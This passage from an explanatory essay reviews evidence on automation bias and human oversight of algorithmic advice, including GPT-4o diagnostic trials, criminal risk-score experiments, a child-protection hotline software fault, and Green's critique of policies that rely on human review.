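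*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial that randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received recommendations in which researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

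The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases when all the advice was correct and 76.1% when the advice was wrong in three cases. If the whole drop came from those three cases, the doctors still diagnosed about 62% of them correctly. Training did not fully protect the doctors from wrong advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been unaided.

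In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses. In a random selection of consultations, the assistant ran without showing the doctor anything, which let the researchers distinguish doctors who followed its suggestions from those who reached the same diagnosis on their own.

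When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis agreed with it 56% of the time if they could see it and 39% if they could not. Most of the agreement therefore came from doctors making the same mistake on their own. The 17-point difference may reflect automation bias, but it could also be chance (*p* = 0.09). Overall, the assistant was useful, with the correct diagnosis among the doctors' top three in 75% of consultations with it and 62% without it. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

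These trials are recent, but they tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are right less often than current models. The average benefit of current models' advice should therefore be larger. Doctors' responses to the remaining errors are harder to predict. A doctor who has not seen a mistake for weeks may well check less carefully than participants who saw one in every second or third case.

### Risk scores in front of lay people and judges

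The best-known experiments on courts are by Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019). They asked online workers to read short profiles of real defendants and estimate the chance that each would miss court or be arrested again. Seeing a risk score made workers' forecasts more accurate, but still less accurate than the score alone. Workers could not judge their own accuracy or the tool's, and the score raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. In a second set of experiments, participants did not adjust how much they relied on the tool based on how well it performed.

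These results are weak evidence about judges. The workers had no legal training, heard no lawyers and had no reason to fear a newspaper story about a released defendant. They also had little information beyond what the tool used, so they had hardly any chance of finding an exception that justified an override. The experiments do show that people given the same facts as a formula tend to make its predictions worse when they adjust them. The mid-Atlantic judges who decided from a written report were in a similar position.

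Experiments with real judges have not tested whether they catch wrong advice. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) gave judges a written case to sentence and varied whether the defendant was poor and whether the file included a risk assessment. The assessment made prison less likely for a relatively affluent defendant and more likely for a poor one. The judges evidently interpreted the same information differently depending on whether the defendant was poor, but the study did not include a deliberate error for them to catch.

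Officials in Maryland's courts sometimes miscalculated the sentence that the state's guidelines recommended, which accidentally created something close to an experiment with planted errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises research on these cases. Judges were more likely to follow mistakenly low recommendations for violent offences, but tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. They may have recognised the high recommendations as errors, or they may just have preferred shorter sentences. A judge who always reduces the recommended sentence would correct high errors and leave low ones uncorrected, without noticing either.

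### A software fault at a child-protection hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an accidental experiment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that used public records to score each case from 1 to 20. When the tool rated a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it flagged the case for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

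A software fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories and showed some workers the wrong score. Most of the errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory flag. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions up to the end of 2017.

Workers investigated 66% of the cases the tool flagged, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. After visiting these families, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose scores should have been higher and 15% of the others. The workers seem to have recognised real need, although there are no visit findings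 for families whose calls they closed.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the family in the county's records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool was introduced in 2016, and workers hired later might rely on the score more. The tool didn't explain its scores. An explanation might have revealed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from checking the records.

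These results don't prove that anyone noticed an error. Workers who ignored the score and decided from the call and the records would also agree with the correct score more often than with the faulty one. But the actual workers did not ignore the tool completely, since their decisions followed the correct scores more closely after its launch. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have received a mandatory flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

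But the displayed score cannot easily explain that rise, because among cases that should have had the flag, workers investigated about the same share whether the screen showed a high score or a low one. Perhaps the tool prompted them to examine the records more carefully, or perhaps something else changed in 2016, although the researchers know of no change in policy. In either case, having their own source of the facts protected the workers against the fault.

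### Selectivity compared

Some of these studies allow a rough calculation of selectivity, the gap between the two override rates:

| Group | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | at least 20% | 20% | about 0 or more |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | at least 25% | 19% | at least 6 points |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | at least 46% | 18% | at least 28 points |
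| Doctors in Pakistan with GPT-4o | at least 62% | 10% | at least 52 points |
| Hotline workers, mandatory flags | 43% | under 34% | over 9 points |

The first four rows are minimums, because someone who rejected a wrong answer may have replaced it with another wrong one. The fourth row also assumes that the planted errors did no harm in the other three cases. The hotline figure is also a minimum, because the 34% covers all flagged cases, including the mistaken ones.

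The 42 points for emergency doctors in Seoul fall within the same range. Selectivity was positive almost everywhere, so people did filter advice to some extent, but it was often too low to help much. Over the 40 mammograms with mixed suggestions, a very experienced reader would have corrected about 5.5 of the 12 wrong categories and replaced about 5 of the 28 right ones with wrong ones. An inexperienced reader would have corrected 2.4 and introduced 5.7 new errors, and would have done better by copying every suggestion.

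About 30% of the doctors in Pakistan never consulted the advice, and many of the others probably knew the answer already, so the high figure there doesn't mean that they were unusually good at detecting errors. The hotline workers also had their own information to rely on.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some uses of facial recognition.

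Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do the checking the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore make faulty tools look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to frontline staff. Green would not hand the decisions to algorithms instead, but would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the tool only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

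The clinical experiments mostly support the first claim. By the minimum estimate, inexperienced mammogram readers filtered out none of the wrong advice, and clinicians shown biased predictions did worse than clinicians shown none. The hotline is the best counterexample, but even there workers investigated 57% of the families that the tool had flagged by mistake, so a policy of relying on staff to stop errors would have failed in most of those cases.

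Imperfect oversight can still be better than none, and experiments whose case files contain little information tend to understate what it can do. The Dane County commissioner, for instance, probably judged the risk of violent crime better than the PSA would have alone. Green's evidence is a reason not to treat oversight as a guarantee, but it does not show that removing the human would improve decisions, and Green does not claim that it would.

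None of these experiments tests Green's second claim, which is about politics. The *Loomis* ruling fits the claim fairly well, since the court kept a secret formula in use and relied on judges to give the score the right weight.

Results differ so much between settings that Green's demand for evidence from each one seems reasonable. Agencies can't rely on a chance software fault to provide that evidence, but they could plant wrong advice in old cases and ask their own staff to decide them with the full file, the usual records and the usual time limit. This would cost less than a trial in live hearings or clinics, and a missed error would not harm any defendant or patient. The test would leave out public scrutiny and the fatigue of a real shift, so a good result would be strong evidence that staff are able to catch errors but weaker evidence that they would do so in live cases.
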